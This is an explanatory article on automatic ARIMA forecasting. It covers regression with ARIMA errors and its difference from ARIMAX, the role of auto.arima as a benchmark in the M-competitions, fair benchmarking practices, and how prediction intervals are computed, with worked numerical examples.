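$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{1,t} + \dots + \beta_r x_{r,t} + n_t$$

where $x_{1,t}$ is the value of the first regressor at time $t$, $\beta_1$ is its effect and $n_t$ is the part of the series that the regressors do not explain. An ordinary regression treats $n_t$ as white noise. Here it follows an ARIMA model, and the stepwise search chooses the orders of that model.

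The textbook's example relates quarterly growth in US consumer spending to growth in income from 1970 to 2010. Given income growth as a regressor, auto.arima selected ARIMA(1,0,2) errors and estimated a coefficient of 0.203, with a standard error of 0.046. The model therefore predicts that if income growth is one percentage point higher, spending growth will be about 0.2 points higher in the same quarter. The textbook says that spending may take months to respond, for instance after someone loses a job. Since auto.arima does not create lagged regressors, an analyst would have to supply the previous quarter's income growth as another column to allow for this delay.

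If the errors need differencing, the software differences the series and all the regressors in the same way. With one regressor and one difference, the model becomes

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \beta_1(x_{1,t} - x_{1,t-1}) + (n_t - n_{t-1})$$

Differencing removes the constant $\beta_0$ but doesn't change the meaning of $\beta_1$. It guards against spurious regression, in which two unrelated series appear related because both wander or trend. The textbook page *9.1 Estimation* notes that a regression on the undifferenced data still gives consistent estimates if the non-stationary variables are cointegrated, meaning that some combination of them is stationary.

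### How this differs from ARIMAX

Many people call any ARIMA model with regressors ARIMAX. Strictly, an ARIMAX model has past outcomes and regressors on the right-hand side of the same equation. *The ARIMAX model muddle* (R-bloggers, 2010), a copy of a post by Hyndman, explains that this makes the regressor's coefficient hard to interpret.

Take a shop whose weekly sales depend on price and on a holiday indicator, which is 1 in holiday weeks and 0 otherwise. The coefficients are again chosen for easy arithmetic. The regression with ARIMA errors is

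$$y_t = 200 - 20\,\text{price}_t + 30\,\text{holiday}_t + n_t, \qquad n_t = 0.5\,n_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

and an ARIMAX model with the same price and holiday coefficients is

$$y_t = 150 - 20\,\text{price}_t + 30\,\text{holiday}_t + 0.5\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

At a price of 5 with no holidays, both models have a long-run mean of 100. Last week the price was 5, there was no holiday and the shop sold 106 units, so $n_t$ was 6. Next week is a holiday, and the shop will cut the price to 4, then return it to 5 afterwards.

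| Week | Price | Holiday | Regression part | Expected $n_t$ | Forecast, ARIMA errors | Forecast, ARIMAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 150 | 3 | 153 | 153 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 100 | 1.5 | 101.5 | 126.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 100 | 0.75 | 100.75 | 113.25 |

In the first model, the price cut and the holiday add 50 units in week 1 and nothing afterwards. In the ARIMAX model, half of those 50 units carry over into week 2 and a quarter into week 3. A permanent price cut of 1 would raise weekly sales by 20 in the first model, and by 20 at first and eventually 20 / (1 − 0.5) = 40 in the ARIMAX model.

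Substituting for $n_{t-1}$ shows where the difference comes from. With one regressor and one autoregressive term, the regression with ARIMA errors can be written as

$$y_t = (1-\phi)\beta_0 + \phi\,y_{t-1} + \beta x_t - \phi\beta x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

The ARIMAX model lacks the term $-\phi\beta x_{t-1}$, which cancels the part of last week's sales that came from last week's regressor. In week 2 of the example, the corresponding terms for price and holiday add up to 40 − 15 = 25 units. After an ordinary week they would add up to 50, and the ARIMAX model always includes that amount in its constant (150 instead of 100). The two forecasts therefore differ by 50 − 25 = 25 units.

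Hyndman writes that neither model is much better for forecasting, but he prefers regression with ARIMA errors because its coefficients are easier to interpret. Hamaker and Mulder (2026), in *Dynamic regression*, put more weight on the difference in fit. They show that the models are equivalent if there is no autoregression, or if the regressor is time or a power of time, but otherwise generally fit data differently. The table exaggerates the practical gap, because fitting both models to the same sales would give each its own coefficients. Still, if promotions have lingering effects, auto.arima will miss them unless the user supplies lagged regressors.

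### What the code does with the supplied columns

When a user supplies regressors, auto.arima works through these steps:

1. It sets aside any column that never changes, then checks the others for redundancy. If one column is an exact combination of the others and a constant, the program stops with the error "xreg is rank deficient".
2. It regresses the series on the remaining columns by least squares and keeps the residuals.
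3. It applies the seasonal-strength rule to those residuals to choose D. If seasonal differencing would turn any regressor into a constant, it lowers D by one.
4. It applies the KPSS test to the residuals, after any seasonal difference, to choose d. It makes the same check on the regressors and lowers d by one if necessary.
5. It searches for the other orders, fitting each candidate to the original series with all the original regressors. These include any constant columns that it set aside in the first step.

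The preliminary regression affects only the differencing. For the final model, the program estimates the regression and ARIMA coefficients together.

Calendar indicators often fail the redundancy check. With one indicator for each day of the week, exactly one equals 1 on any date, so the seven columns always add up to a constant. Dropping one column solves the problem without losing information. A GitHub user reported the same error from StatsForecast with sets of month and weekday indicators, and removing both sets made it disappear. fable handles the problem differently. When LZago, a Posit forum user, included a holiday indicator, fable removed it and printed a message. Another user replied that the column was probably constant. A holiday column can easily be constant in tests with short training periods, since some periods may contain no holiday.

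Regressors can also change the differencing in ways a user might not expect. Suppose a daily sales series has a weekly pattern strong enough for D = 1, and the user supplies six weekday indicators. Each indicator repeats every seven days, so its seasonal difference is always zero and the program lowers D to 0. The model then has fixed weekday effects, whereas a seasonal difference would have let the weekly pattern drift. A straight-line trend also has a constant difference, so supplying one as a regressor lowers d from 1 to 0.

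In the second step, the program may take too few differences when there are several trending regressors. Least squares minimizes the squared residuals, so they may look more stationary than the true errors, and the KPSS test's usual critical values do not account for this.

### Comparing sets of regressors

An analyst can still use auto.arima to choose regressors by running it once for each possible set and keeping the model with the lowest AICc. The textbook recommends this method. Each added regressor has to improve the fit enough to outweigh the AICc penalty for its coefficient.

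Suppose the shop has 104 weeks of data, and auto.arima selects one autoregressive term, a constant and no differencing in all four runs. The log likelihoods below are invented for illustration.

| Regressors | Parameters | Log likelihood | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −420 | 846.2 |
| Price | 4 | −412 | 832.4 |
| Holiday | 4 | −409 | 826.4 |
| Price and holiday | 5 | −398 | 806.6 |

The analyst would keep both regressors. The comparison is valid only if d and D are the same in every run, because AICc values are not comparable between models with different differencing. The orders p, q, P and Q could have differed between runs.

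The program may choose different values of d for the models with and without price, because regressors affect that choice. If price rose gradually over the two years while sales fell, sales alone would look non-stationary and the program would probably difference them. After the regression accounted for price, the residuals might look stationary and need no differencing. The two AICc values would then not be comparable, so the analyst could not use them to evaluate price as a regressor.

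The solution is to give auto.arima the same d and D in every run. If any of the sets needs a difference, differencing in all of them is usually safer. Another option is to compare forecast errors on held-out data, which are comparable whatever the differencing, but Hyndman and Khandakar caution that there are often too few of these errors for reliable conclusions.

Searching over many regressors is also slow and often selects irrelevant ones. Ten candidates give 1,024 possible sets, and each set needs its own search for the ARIMA orders. In a long series, an irrelevant regressor lowers the AIC by chance about 16% of the time. With ten irrelevant and mutually uncorrelated regressors, the set with the lowest AIC would include at least one of them about 82% of the time. AICc reduces this risk only slightly unless the series is short.

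### Software that tests some regressors

Some older programs test certain regressors automatically. TRAMO and the US Census Bureau's seasonal adjustment program, X-13ARIMA-SEATS, can test for calendar effects, such as the number of Saturdays in a month or the date of Easter, and drop those that do not improve the model enough. They can also search for outliers by trying indicators for one-off spikes and lasting level shifts at different dates, and keeping those with large enough t-statistics. An automatic model from either program can therefore contain regressors that the user never supplied, whereas auto.arima adds only a constant or drift.

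These tests suit the programs' main use, removing calendar effects from official statistics. They are not a general search for outside variables that might help a forecast.

In MATLAB, a commercial package, the analyst does more of the work. MathWorks, its developer, documents a procedure for choosing both the regression and the error model. The analyst first makes the variables stationary, preferably by transforming them all the same way, and then fits a regression with all the predictors and a provisional error model with two autoregressive terms. The analyst then extracts the regression errors and uses them to find a better ARIMA model.

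### Future values of the regressors

A model that includes price cannot forecast next month's sales without next month's price. Nixtla's guide to using regressors with StatsForecast lists three options: supply the future values, forecast them, or remove the regressor from the model. Holidays are known years ahead, and a retailer may know its own planned prices. Temperature and competitors' prices have to be forecast. A regressor with a delayed effect is easier to use because the values needed for the first few steps of the forecast may already be known.

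The software treats the future regressor values it receives as certain. MathWorks' *Regression Models with Time Series Errors* states that the company's software treats predictors as "nonstochastic" for estimation and inference. The forecast function for auto.arima models likewise takes one set of future values, with no input for their uncertainty.

If the forecast of a regressor has an error variance of $\sigma_x^2$, and that error is independent of the error in forecasting $n_t$, which has variance $\sigma_n^2$, the variance of the sales forecast error should be

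$$\beta^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_n^2$$

The software reports only the second term. Suppose the shop's price coefficient is −20, the price forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5 and $\sigma_n$ is 10. Price uncertainty then contributes 20 × 0.5 = 10 units, the same as $\sigma_n$, and the correct standard deviation is about 14.1. The software would give an 80% interval of ±12.8 units around the forecast, but the interval should be ±18.1. If both errors are normal, the reported interval would contain the outcome only about 64% of the time.

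An analyst can account for uncertainty about future prices by simulating many price paths, simulating sales for each one, and pooling the results. This requires a separate model of price, which auto.arima does not provide.

Researchers who use bootstrapped intervals, which resample past errors, should also check their software version. The change log *forecast (development version)* lists a correction to how the forecast function passes on regressors when a user requests these intervals. The correction came after version 9.0.2, released in March 2026.

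### Equal information in a comparison

Nixtla's guide shows that regressors can affect a benchmark score. It forecasts 28 days of sales for one food product at a Walmart store, using the price and an indicator for days when customers could pay with SNAP, a US food assistance programme. AutoARIMA's mean absolute error was 12.18 without these regressors and 11.42 with them, a reduction of about 6%. The algorithm was the same in both runs, so the gain came from the added information, but one product over four weeks is weak evidence of the usual size of the benefit.

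Suppose a new model that used price and SNAP days had an error of 11.3 on the same data. Its error would be 7% lower than that of AutoARIMA without regressors, but only 1% lower than that of AutoARIMA with them. A researcher who reported only the first comparison would credit the new model with an advantage that came mostly from its inputs.

Giving the benchmark the same regressors as the new model is a fairer test of the forecasting method. If the new model uses only past values of the series, the benchmark should also run without regressors. Reporting the benchmark with and without regressors helps separate the gain from the extra information from the gain from the method. It also shows when regressors make automatic ARIMA worse, which can happen when they are irrelevant or the series is too short to estimate their effects well.

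The regressors' future values need the same care. A realistic test supplies the weather forecast that was available when each prediction was made. If a study instead gives its models the temperatures that actually occurred, all of them will look more accurate than they would be in use, especially those that rely most on temperature.

Even with identical inputs, automatic ARIMA estimates each effect from a single series. Two years of weekly sales contain only two Christmas weeks, so the coefficient of a Christmas indicator is estimated from two observations and absorbs much of the effect of anything else that happened in those weeks. A model trained on thousands of products can use all their sales data to estimate the Christmas effect. If it forecasts better as a result, that is a real advantage of the method, provided the comparison makes clear that the model also learned from other series.

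## Why automatic ARIMA became a default benchmark

Researchers who propose a forecasting method usually run the benchmark themselves, and they want the new method to win. A good benchmark leaves little room for that preference to affect the result, because it needs no hand tuning and anyone can reproduce its forecasts with free software. It is also fast enough to run on thousands of series and accurate enough to be worth beating. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) lists similar criteria for choosing the 24 benchmarks in a contest to forecast Walmart's sales: popularity, availability, ease of use and low computing requirements.

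By 2018, automatic ARIMA was a usual benchmark. Hyndman's post from that year, *A forecast ensemble benchmark* (copied on R-bloggers), lists it among four typical ones, along with the naive forecast, the seasonal naive forecast and automatic ETS. Hyndman writes that every week he receives papers whose new methods cannot beat even the simplest benchmark, and that these papers are rejected without review.

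### How well it meets the requirements

The automatic search removes most of the tuning, but the user still has to supply the season length and, by default, decide whether to transform the data. ARIMA models assume errors with constant variance, so Hyndman and Khandakar took logarithms of monthly visitor numbers to Australia before running auto.arima. They did not transform their other three example series.

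Automatic ARIMA's forecasts are reproducible as long as the software and settings stay the same. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (Jerome and Simon, 2026) compared pretrained forecasting models with classical methods on 30 datasets, using three random seeds. ARIMA gave identical results each time, while the MASE of the fine-tuned neural networks had a standard deviation of about 0.06 across seeds.

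Because auto.arima is free software, anyone can rerun it on the same data and check its results. In *R vs Autobox vs ForecastPro vs …*, on R-bloggers, Hyndman complains that commercial vendors had not published updated results since an earlier forecasting competition.

Automatic ARIMA takes little computing time on short series. Jerome and Simon ran four classical methods on all 30 datasets, at up to six training sizes each, in about an hour on an ordinary processor. But they had to restrict ARIMA to run this fast, and fitting long seasonal series takes much longer.

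### What beating it shows

Seasonal naive is easy to beat because it copies the noise in last year's figures along with the pattern. Suppose monthly sales follow a fixed seasonal pattern plus independent errors with variance $\sigma^2$. The seasonal naive forecast for next January misses by the difference between two errors, which has a variance of $2\sigma^2$. Averaging the last five Januaries instead gives

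$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{5} = 1.2\,\sigma^2$$

The root mean squared error falls by about 23%, so a complicated new method could beat seasonal naive by a wide margin even if it had only learned to average.

Automatic ARIMA can do this averaging with a seasonal moving-average term, and it can also follow a trend and use the correlation between neighbouring months. To beat it consistently, a new method has to detect a non-linear pattern, learn from other series, do something else automatic ARIMA cannot, or simply choose and estimate its model more reliably. The last is a real possibility, since ETS often beats automatic ARIMA using the same single series. Beating automatic ARIMA is usually better evidence for a method than beating seasonal naive, but it does not show where the improvement came from.

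### The early dispute

In the 1970s, analysts chose ARIMA orders by hand, following the Box-Jenkins procedure. The prevailing advice was that each series had one appropriate model, which an expert had to identify by judgement.

In early studies, simple exponential smoothing methods were more accurate than ARIMA. *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) describes this result in a 1979 study and in the first two M competitions, a series of contests named after Makridakis. The first competition, in 1982, compared 21 methods on up to 1,001 series. Simple exponential smoothing applied to seasonally adjusted data had the lowest average percentage error. *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983) introduced an open peer review of the results in the *Journal of Forecasting*.

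The result is surprising because simple exponential smoothing is itself an ARIMA model. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, note that it corresponds to ARIMA(0,1,1), and that Holt's method, which adds a trend, corresponds to ARIMA(0,2,2). An analyst who chose ARIMA(0,1,1) for every seasonally adjusted series would have roughly matched the best method. The problem was therefore mainly how analysts selected and fitted ARIMA models, rather than what the models could represent.

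Makridakis and Hibon, in *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology*, blamed the Box-Jenkins procedure's use of differencing to remove trend. When they removed and extrapolated the trend in other ways, models with only autoregressive and moving-average terms outperformed those the procedure selected. The number of differences can change a forecast greatly. For the first shop's sales, a model with two differences and no other terms extends last week's rise of 4 units indefinitely, taking the forecast from 114 units to 322 after a year. With one difference and no constant, the forecast stays at 114.

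Makridakis and colleagues add in their review that analysts wrongly assumed the model that best fit past data would also forecast best. They credit better order selection, citing the auto.arima paper, with making ARIMA competitive with exponential smoothing and sometimes better. Hyndman co-wrote both the review and the auto.arima paper, but others can check the evidence from the later competitions.

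### Results from M3 and M4

The third competition, M3, took place in 2000 and used 3,003 series. A new method called Theta won. It is equivalent to simple exponential smoothing plus half the slope of a straight line fitted to the data. Its average error was 13.0% on sMAPE, a measure that divides each error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. An automatic ARIMA entry produced with Forecast Pro averaged 14.0%.

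Hyndman later ran auto.arima on the same series. According to R-bloggers, its sMAPE was 13.85%, compared with 13.13% for ETS and 12.88% for the average of the two forecasts. Hyndman's 2018 post breaks down a similar test by type of data. The table gives each method's MASE.

| M3 data | Seasonal naive | ARIMA | ETS | Theta | Average of ARIMA, ETS and Theta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1.146 | 0.867 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.828 |
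| Quarterly | 1.425 | 1.190 | 1.170 | 1.117 | 1.064 |
| Yearly | 3.172 | 2.964 | 2.860 | 2.774 | 2.690 |
| Other | 3.089 | 1.832 | 1.814 | 2.271 | 1.805 |

Automatic ARIMA's error is 24% lower than seasonal naive's on monthly data, but only 7% lower on yearly data. Its error is higher than that of ETS in every row, though sometimes the difference is negligible.

Hyndman and Khandakar report a 2002 comparison, made before the auto.arima paper, in which exponential smoothing did better than ARIMA on the seasonal M3 series but worse on the annual ones. ARIMA has no such advantage on annual data in the 2018 figures, so the earlier result may have depended on the software.

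Hyndman conjectured that the results were weaker on seasonal data because there are so many seasonal ARIMA models to choose from, which adds uncertainty and harms the forecasts. The ETS family is much smaller, with 30 models, but he argued that it is rich enough for almost all real business and economic series.

The mechanism is plausible because each unnecessary coefficient estimated from $n$ observations raises the expected squared error of a one-step forecast by about $\sigma^2/n$. With 50 observations, four unnecessary coefficients raise the squared error by about 8% and its square root by about 4%. Searching hundreds of models also makes it more likely that one fits the past well by chance.

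The M3 results are inconclusive on whether this is the reason. If it were, ARIMA's disadvantage should be largest on seasonal data, where it has the most models to choose from. Its sMAPE fits this pattern, exceeding that of ETS by 6.3% on monthly data, 3.6% on quarterly data and 0.7% on yearly data. The gaps in MASE run in the opposite order, at 0.2% on monthly data, 1.7% on quarterly data and 3.6% on yearly data.

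The 2018 M4 competition used 100,000 series. *The M4 Competition* reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. Automatic ARIMA was often one of the methods combined. The sixth-place entry, for example, took the median of four automatic methods, including ARIMA and ETS. When Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos reran several methods, a plain average of auto.arima and ETS had almost as low a MASE as the M4 runner-up and was easier and faster to compute.

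A newer test on monthly M4 series supports this. Ebrahim and El-Kotory scored methods by OWA, which divides a method's sMAPE and MASE by those of a naive forecast with seasonal adjustment, then averages the two ratios. A combination of ETS, ARIMA and a variant of Theta scored 0.867, a 13% improvement on the naive forecast. Theta alone scored 0.926, a 7% improvement.

On its own, automatic ARIMA did best on hourly data. temporalcv's *Benchmark Results* (2025), part of the documentation for a Python package, covers 4,773 M4 series. AutoARIMA was the most accurate method on the hourly series and had the best mean error overall. AutoETS was most accurate on quarterly, monthly and weekly data, an automatic version of Theta on yearly data, and the naive forecast on daily data. In Nixtla's *ARIMA experiments*, AutoARIMA had a MASE of 0.92 on the hourly series, compared with 1.78 for Prophet, Facebook's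 forecasting program. Hourly series make up only 0.4% of M4, so this strength barely affects the competition's overall averages.

### A warning from M5

Entrants in the M5 Accuracy track predicted daily sales for 28 days. The data included 30,490 series for individual products in individual stores, plus totals by product, department, store and state, making 42,840 series in all. Entrants in a parallel track, M5 Uncertainty, predicted quantiles. The accuracy score resembled MASE but used squared errors, gave more weight to products with higher revenue, and gave equal weight to all 12 levels of aggregation.

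One of the benchmarks fitted an automatic exponential smoothing model to each product in each store and added up the forecasts to get the totals. Only 415 of the 5,507 teams, or 7.5%, beat it. Seasonal naive was beaten by 1,972 teams, but almost four in five of those did not beat exponential smoothing.

Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, thinks the 7.5% figure deserved more attention. Even the winning entry beat the benchmark, bottom-up exponential smoothing, on only 58.5% of series, and the benchmark beat all five top entries on 19.3%. He cautions that some teams may have lost interest after a first attempt, and that Walmart relies little on promotions, which makes its sales easier for simple methods to forecast than those of many other retailers. The best entries were still much more accurate overall, with the winner's error about 22% lower than the benchmark's.

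ARIMA's ranking depended heavily on how the organisers used it. Scores for selected benchmarks are below; lower is better. "Top-down" means the organisers forecast total sales and divided the forecast among products in proportion to recent sales.

| M5 benchmark | All levels | Total sales | Single product in one store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic exponential smoothing, bottom-up | 0.671 | 0.426 | 0.915 |
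| ARIMA with regressors, top-down | 0.691 | 0.374 | 0.912 |
| ARIMA, top-down | 0.796 | 0.615 | 0.910 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.847 | 0.560 | 1.176 |
| ARIMA, bottom-up | 0.908 | 0.829 | 0.917 |
| Simple exponential smoothing, no season, bottom-up | 0.969 | 0.921 | 0.932 |

Bottom-up ARIMA and automatic exponential smoothing are almost equally accurate for single products, but ARIMA's error is nearly twice as large for total sales. The likely reason is that many of the ARIMA models missed or underestimated the weekly pattern, since their score for total sales is close to that of a method with no seasonal pattern.

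This omission can have little effect on the error for one product but a large effect on the error for the total. Suppose 1,000 products each sell 0.3 units more on a weekend day than a flat forecast predicts, and each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Missing the weekend effect raises the root mean squared error for one product from 1 to $\sqrt{1 + 0.3^2}$, or 1.04. In the total, the noise partly cancels and has a standard deviation of only 31.6, but the missed effect adds up to 300 units. The error for the total is therefore about 302, more than nine times what it would be with the weekend effect included.

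Automatic ARIMA is prone to this mistake. In the example, seasonal strength is only about 0.02, far below the 0.64 threshold for taking a seasonal difference. The program may still include a seasonal autoregressive term. With a coefficient of 0.3, however, the forecast weekly pattern shrinks to 30% of its latest size in the first week and to less than 1% by the fourth. An ETS model with a seasonal component repeats the pattern at full size.

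In M5, bottom-up ARIMA was easier to beat than seasonal naive. The usual ranking of benchmarks by difficulty may therefore not hold on a new dataset, which is a reason to run several.

### The case against using it alone

Automatic ARIMA is often not the best classical method. Jerome and Simon compared ARIMA, ETS, seasonal naive and XGBoost (a machine-learning method built from decision trees) on 30 datasets, and each method was the best on between 6 and 11 of them. The same objection applies to any single classical method, and a benchmark does not have to be the best method. But a paper that reports only ARIMA does not show whether ETS would have beaten the new method, and adding ETS takes one more line of code.

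Combinations of forecasts are a harder benchmark to beat. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compares 33 ways of combining forecasts on 50 datasets and finds that combining consistently improves accuracy. Methods that learn how to combine forecasts did significantly better than simple averages. But combinations do not always beat their best member. In M5, the average of bottom-up ETS and bottom-up ARIMA scored 0.723, better than ARIMA but worse than ETS alone.

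One reason to keep ARIMA as a separate benchmark is that its errors are easier to interpret, because they come from one model. Another is that averaging point forecasts does not produce a predictive distribution. Hyndman's function for combining ETS, ARIMA and Theta reuses the prediction intervals from ETS, and he notes that combining intervals is more difficult. But for point forecasts, a researcher who has already run ETS and ARIMA can add their average with almost no extra work.

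Speed is a more practical problem. In Nixtla's experiments, AutoARIMA took about nine times as long on M4's 414 hourly series as on its 4,227 daily ones, or more than 90 times as long per series. Researchers can test a random sample of the series if the full set would take too long. Many instead shorten the history or the seasonal period, which can weaken the benchmark.

### How a comparison becomes unfair by accident

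It is easy to set the wrong season length. M4 labelled its series "daily" or "hourly" without giving a seasonal period. Castle and colleagues point out that daily data could cover five weekdays or all seven days, and that hourly data can have a weekly cycle of 168 hours as well as a daily one of 24. AutoARIMA accepts only one season length, so even a careful user with such hourly data has to leave either the daily or the weekly cycle out of the seasonal terms.

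Researchers may also deliberately shorten the seasonal period to save time. Jerome and Simon capped it at 24 observations and fitted ARIMA to at most the latest 200 training observations. These limits have little effect on how ARIMA models the season in hourly data, but they prevent it from modelling the main cycle in several other datasets.

| Data | Actual season | Season given to ARIMA | Time covered by 200 observations |
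|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, every 15 minutes | 96 periods (a day) | 6 hours | 50 hours |
| Weather, every 10 minutes | 144 periods (a day) | 4 hours | 33 hours |
| Illness, weekly | 52 periods (a year) | 24 weeks | Just under 4 years |
| Wind farms, every minute | 1,440 periods (a day) | 24 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |

With 15-minute data, the seasonal terms relate 6 p.m. to noon instead of to 6 p.m. the day before. The pretrained models in the study could use up to 2,048 past observations, depending on the model. The fitted ARIMA models also received recent history when forecasting, but they could not use it to model a daily cycle because they had no terms for one.

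Jerome and Simon did not re-estimate the ARIMA coefficients before each forecast either. They fitted the models on the first 60% of each series and tested them on the last 20%. For the 15-minute energy data, this left at least 145 days between the fitting data and the test data.

Such a gap matters if the series has changed. The autoregression with a constant of 20 and a coefficient of 0.8 has a long-run mean of 100. If sales have since settled at 130, the old model forecasts 124 for the next week and 119.2 for the week after, and its later forecasts keep falling towards 100. A model refitted to recent data would forecast values near 130. Differenced models are less affected because they have no fixed mean.

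Jerome and Simon disclose all these choices and explain that the limits keep fitting manageable. This lets readers judge which results to trust, because a low score for ARIMA could reflect either the method or the restrictions.

Time limits and fallbacks are harder to detect. Some test programs stop a slow ARIMA fit and substitute a seasonal naive forecast. Using the monthly M3 averages, suppose this happens for a fifth of the series and those series are otherwise typical. The score reported for ARIMA becomes

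$$0.8 \times 0.867 + 0.2 \times 1.146 = 0.923$$

A new method with a MASE of 0.90 would then appear to beat automatic ARIMA, even though automatic ARIMA is more accurate when it runs to completion. Excluding the failed series would also distort the comparison if they are the hardest to forecast.

The choice of software can matter just as much. On M4's daily series, Nixtla's experiments give a MASE of 3.26 for its own implementation, 3.35 for pmdarima and 4.46 for auto.arima in R. A new method with a MASE of 4 would beat auto.arima but lose to the other two. Nixtla develops one of the programs, and a gap this large between such similar algorithms may come from the settings. Results also differ between versions of the same program, though usually by less. Hyndman's two runs of auto.arima on the M3 data gave a MASE of 1.47 and then 1.45.

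A score based on absolute error, such as MASE, can rank a neural network trained to minimise that error above ARIMA, because the median minimises expected absolute error and ARIMA usually forecasts the mean. If a product sells on fewer than half of all days, its median daily sales are zero, so a forecast of no sales at all can have a low absolute error. The M5 organisers wanted forecasts of average sales, so they used squared errors instead.

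### What to report

A paper that uses automatic ARIMA as a benchmark should give enough detail for someone else to reproduce the score:

- **Software:** the program and its version, with any changes to the default search, such as limits on the orders or the use of approximate likelihoods.
- **Data:** the season length for each dataset, any transformation such as logarithms, the regressors, and how much history the model received.
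- **Updating:** how often the researchers selected the orders again and re-estimated the coefficients during the test.
- **Failures:** any time limit, the number of series on which ARIMA failed, and what forecast replaced it.
- **Other benchmarks:** scores for seasonal naive, ETS and, for point forecasts, the average of ETS and ARIMA on the same series.
- **Breakdown:** separate results for each frequency and, where possible, for several test periods. Castle and colleagues found that accuracy rankings on yearly M3 and M4 data could switch when they moved the forecast date.

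## How quantiles are derived from the fitted model

An ARIMA point forecast sets every future error to zero. To compute quantiles, the software also estimates how large those errors might be, using the fitted error variance, and how long their effects will last, using the coefficients.

### The interval formula

If the last observation is $y_T$, the value $h$ periods later equals the point forecast plus the combined effect of the errors that occur in between:

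$$y_{T+h} = \hat{y}_{T+h} + \varepsilon_{T+h} + \psi_1\varepsilon_{T+h-1} + \dots + \psi_{h-1}\varepsilon_{T+1}$$

The psi weight $\psi_j$ is the effect of a one-unit error on the series $j$ periods later, and $\psi_0 = 1$. The model assumes that the errors are uncorrelated and all have the same variance $\sigma^2$, so the variance of the forecast error is

$$\sigma_h^2 = \sigma^2\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\psi_j^2$$

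Hitchcock, in *Prediction Limits*, adds the assumption that the errors are normal, which makes the forecast error normal too. The quantile at level $\tau$ is then

$$q_\tau = \hat{y}_{T+h} + z_\tau\,\sigma_h$$

where $z_\tau$ is the matching quantile of the standard normal distribution: 1.28 for the 90% quantile and 1.96 for the 97.5% quantile.

For example, the ARIMA(2,1,2) model for the electricity series describes yearly changes in generation, with autoregressive coefficients of −1.3032 and −0.4332 and moving-average coefficients of 1.5284 and 0.8340. A one-unit error adds 1 to this year's change, −1.3032 + 1.5284 = 0.2252 to next year's, and −1.3032 × 0.2252 − 0.4332 + 0.8340 = 0.1073 to the following year's. The level of generation is the sum of the changes, so its psi weights are the running totals 1, 1.2252 and 1.3325. If generation in 2004 were 100 billion kilowatt-hours above the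 forecast, the model would raise its forecast for 2005 by about 123 billion.

Hyndman and Khandakar report an error variance of 2,262, or a standard deviation of 47.56. The calculated half-widths match their published intervals.

| Year | Psi weight added | Sum of squared weights | Standard deviation | 95% half-width | Published half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1 | 1 | 47.6 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
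| 2005 | 1.2252 | 2.501 | 75.2 | 147.4 | 147.4 |
| 2006 | 1.3325 | 4.277 | 98.4 | 192.8 | 192.8 |

The choice of d has a large effect on these widths. In a stationary model the psi weights shrink toward zero, so the interval's width levels off. Hitchcock fits a one-lag autoregression with a coefficient of 0.5705 to 35 measurements of a colour property. The half-width of the 95% forecast interval is 9.8 one step ahead, 11.2 two steps ahead and 11.9 ten steps ahead, and stays near 11.9 after that. In a random walk every psi weight is 1. With the same error variance, its half-width ten steps ahead would be 9.8 × √10, or about 31, and would keep growing.

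The formula also treats the estimated coefficients and the chosen orders as correct, which is a separate reason for intervals to be too narrow.

### What the fitting procedure rewards

Nothing in the model search targets a particular quantile. Under the normal assumption, and apart from a small adjustment for the start of the series, the log likelihood is

$$\log L = -\frac{n^*}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_t e_t^2$$

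where $e_t$ is the model's one-step forecast error at time $t$. The best value of $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error, and substituting it leaves a score that depends on the data only through that average. AICc then adds its penalty for the number of parameters.

Suppose one model's past errors are always +10 or −10, while another's are zero 90% of the time and otherwise +31.6 or −31.6 with equal probability. Both have an average squared error of 100, so with the same number of parameters they have the same AICc. The formula puts the 97.5% quantile 19.6 units above the forecast for both, but the correct distance is 10 for the first model and 31.6 for the second.

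If the errors are normal, the mean and variance determine every quantile, and maximum likelihood estimates them efficiently. If the errors are not normal, the model with the lowest AICc can still give poor quantiles. For longer horizons, the program calculates the spread from the one-step fit using the psi weights, without checking it against past errors at those horizons.

### What the formula fixes in advance

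At any one horizon, the mean and standard deviation determine the whole forecast distribution. Matching upper and lower quantiles are always equally far from the mean, and the tails are always as thick as those of a normal distribution. The 95% interval is therefore 1.53 times as wide as the 80% interval for any series, as it is in the electricity forecast for both 2004 and 2013.

The spread of the ARIMA forecast distribution grows with the horizon but does not depend on the current level of the series or on the regressors, which affect only its centre. The ETS model that Hyndman and Khandakar fitted to the same electricity data has errors proportional to the level, with a standard deviation of 2.59% of the forecast. That is about 8 billion kilowatt-hours at the start of the series, when generation was below 300 billion, and about 101 billion in 2004. The ARIMA model's errors have a standard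 deviation of 48 billion throughout. The half-width of its 95% interval for 2013 is 358 billion, against 1,359 billion for ETS. The two models' average past errors are similar, so most of this difference comes from their assumptions about uncertainty.

### Volatile markets and promotions

Financial markets tend to alternate between calm and turbulent periods. Suppose a price follows a random walk whose daily changes are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 on the 80% of days that are calm and 3 on the rest. An ARIMA model estimates a single variance of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6, which gives a 95% interval of ±3.16 for the next day. The interval covers 99.8% of outcomes on calm days but only 71% on turbulent ones. Average coverage is 94%, so the problem would be hard to detect from coverage over the whole period.

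The tails are also too thin. Over all days, the 80% interval is too wide and covers 87% of outcomes, but outcomes exceed the 99% quantile about 2.1% of the time. They exceed the 99.9% quantile about 1% of the time, which is about ten times as often as expected.

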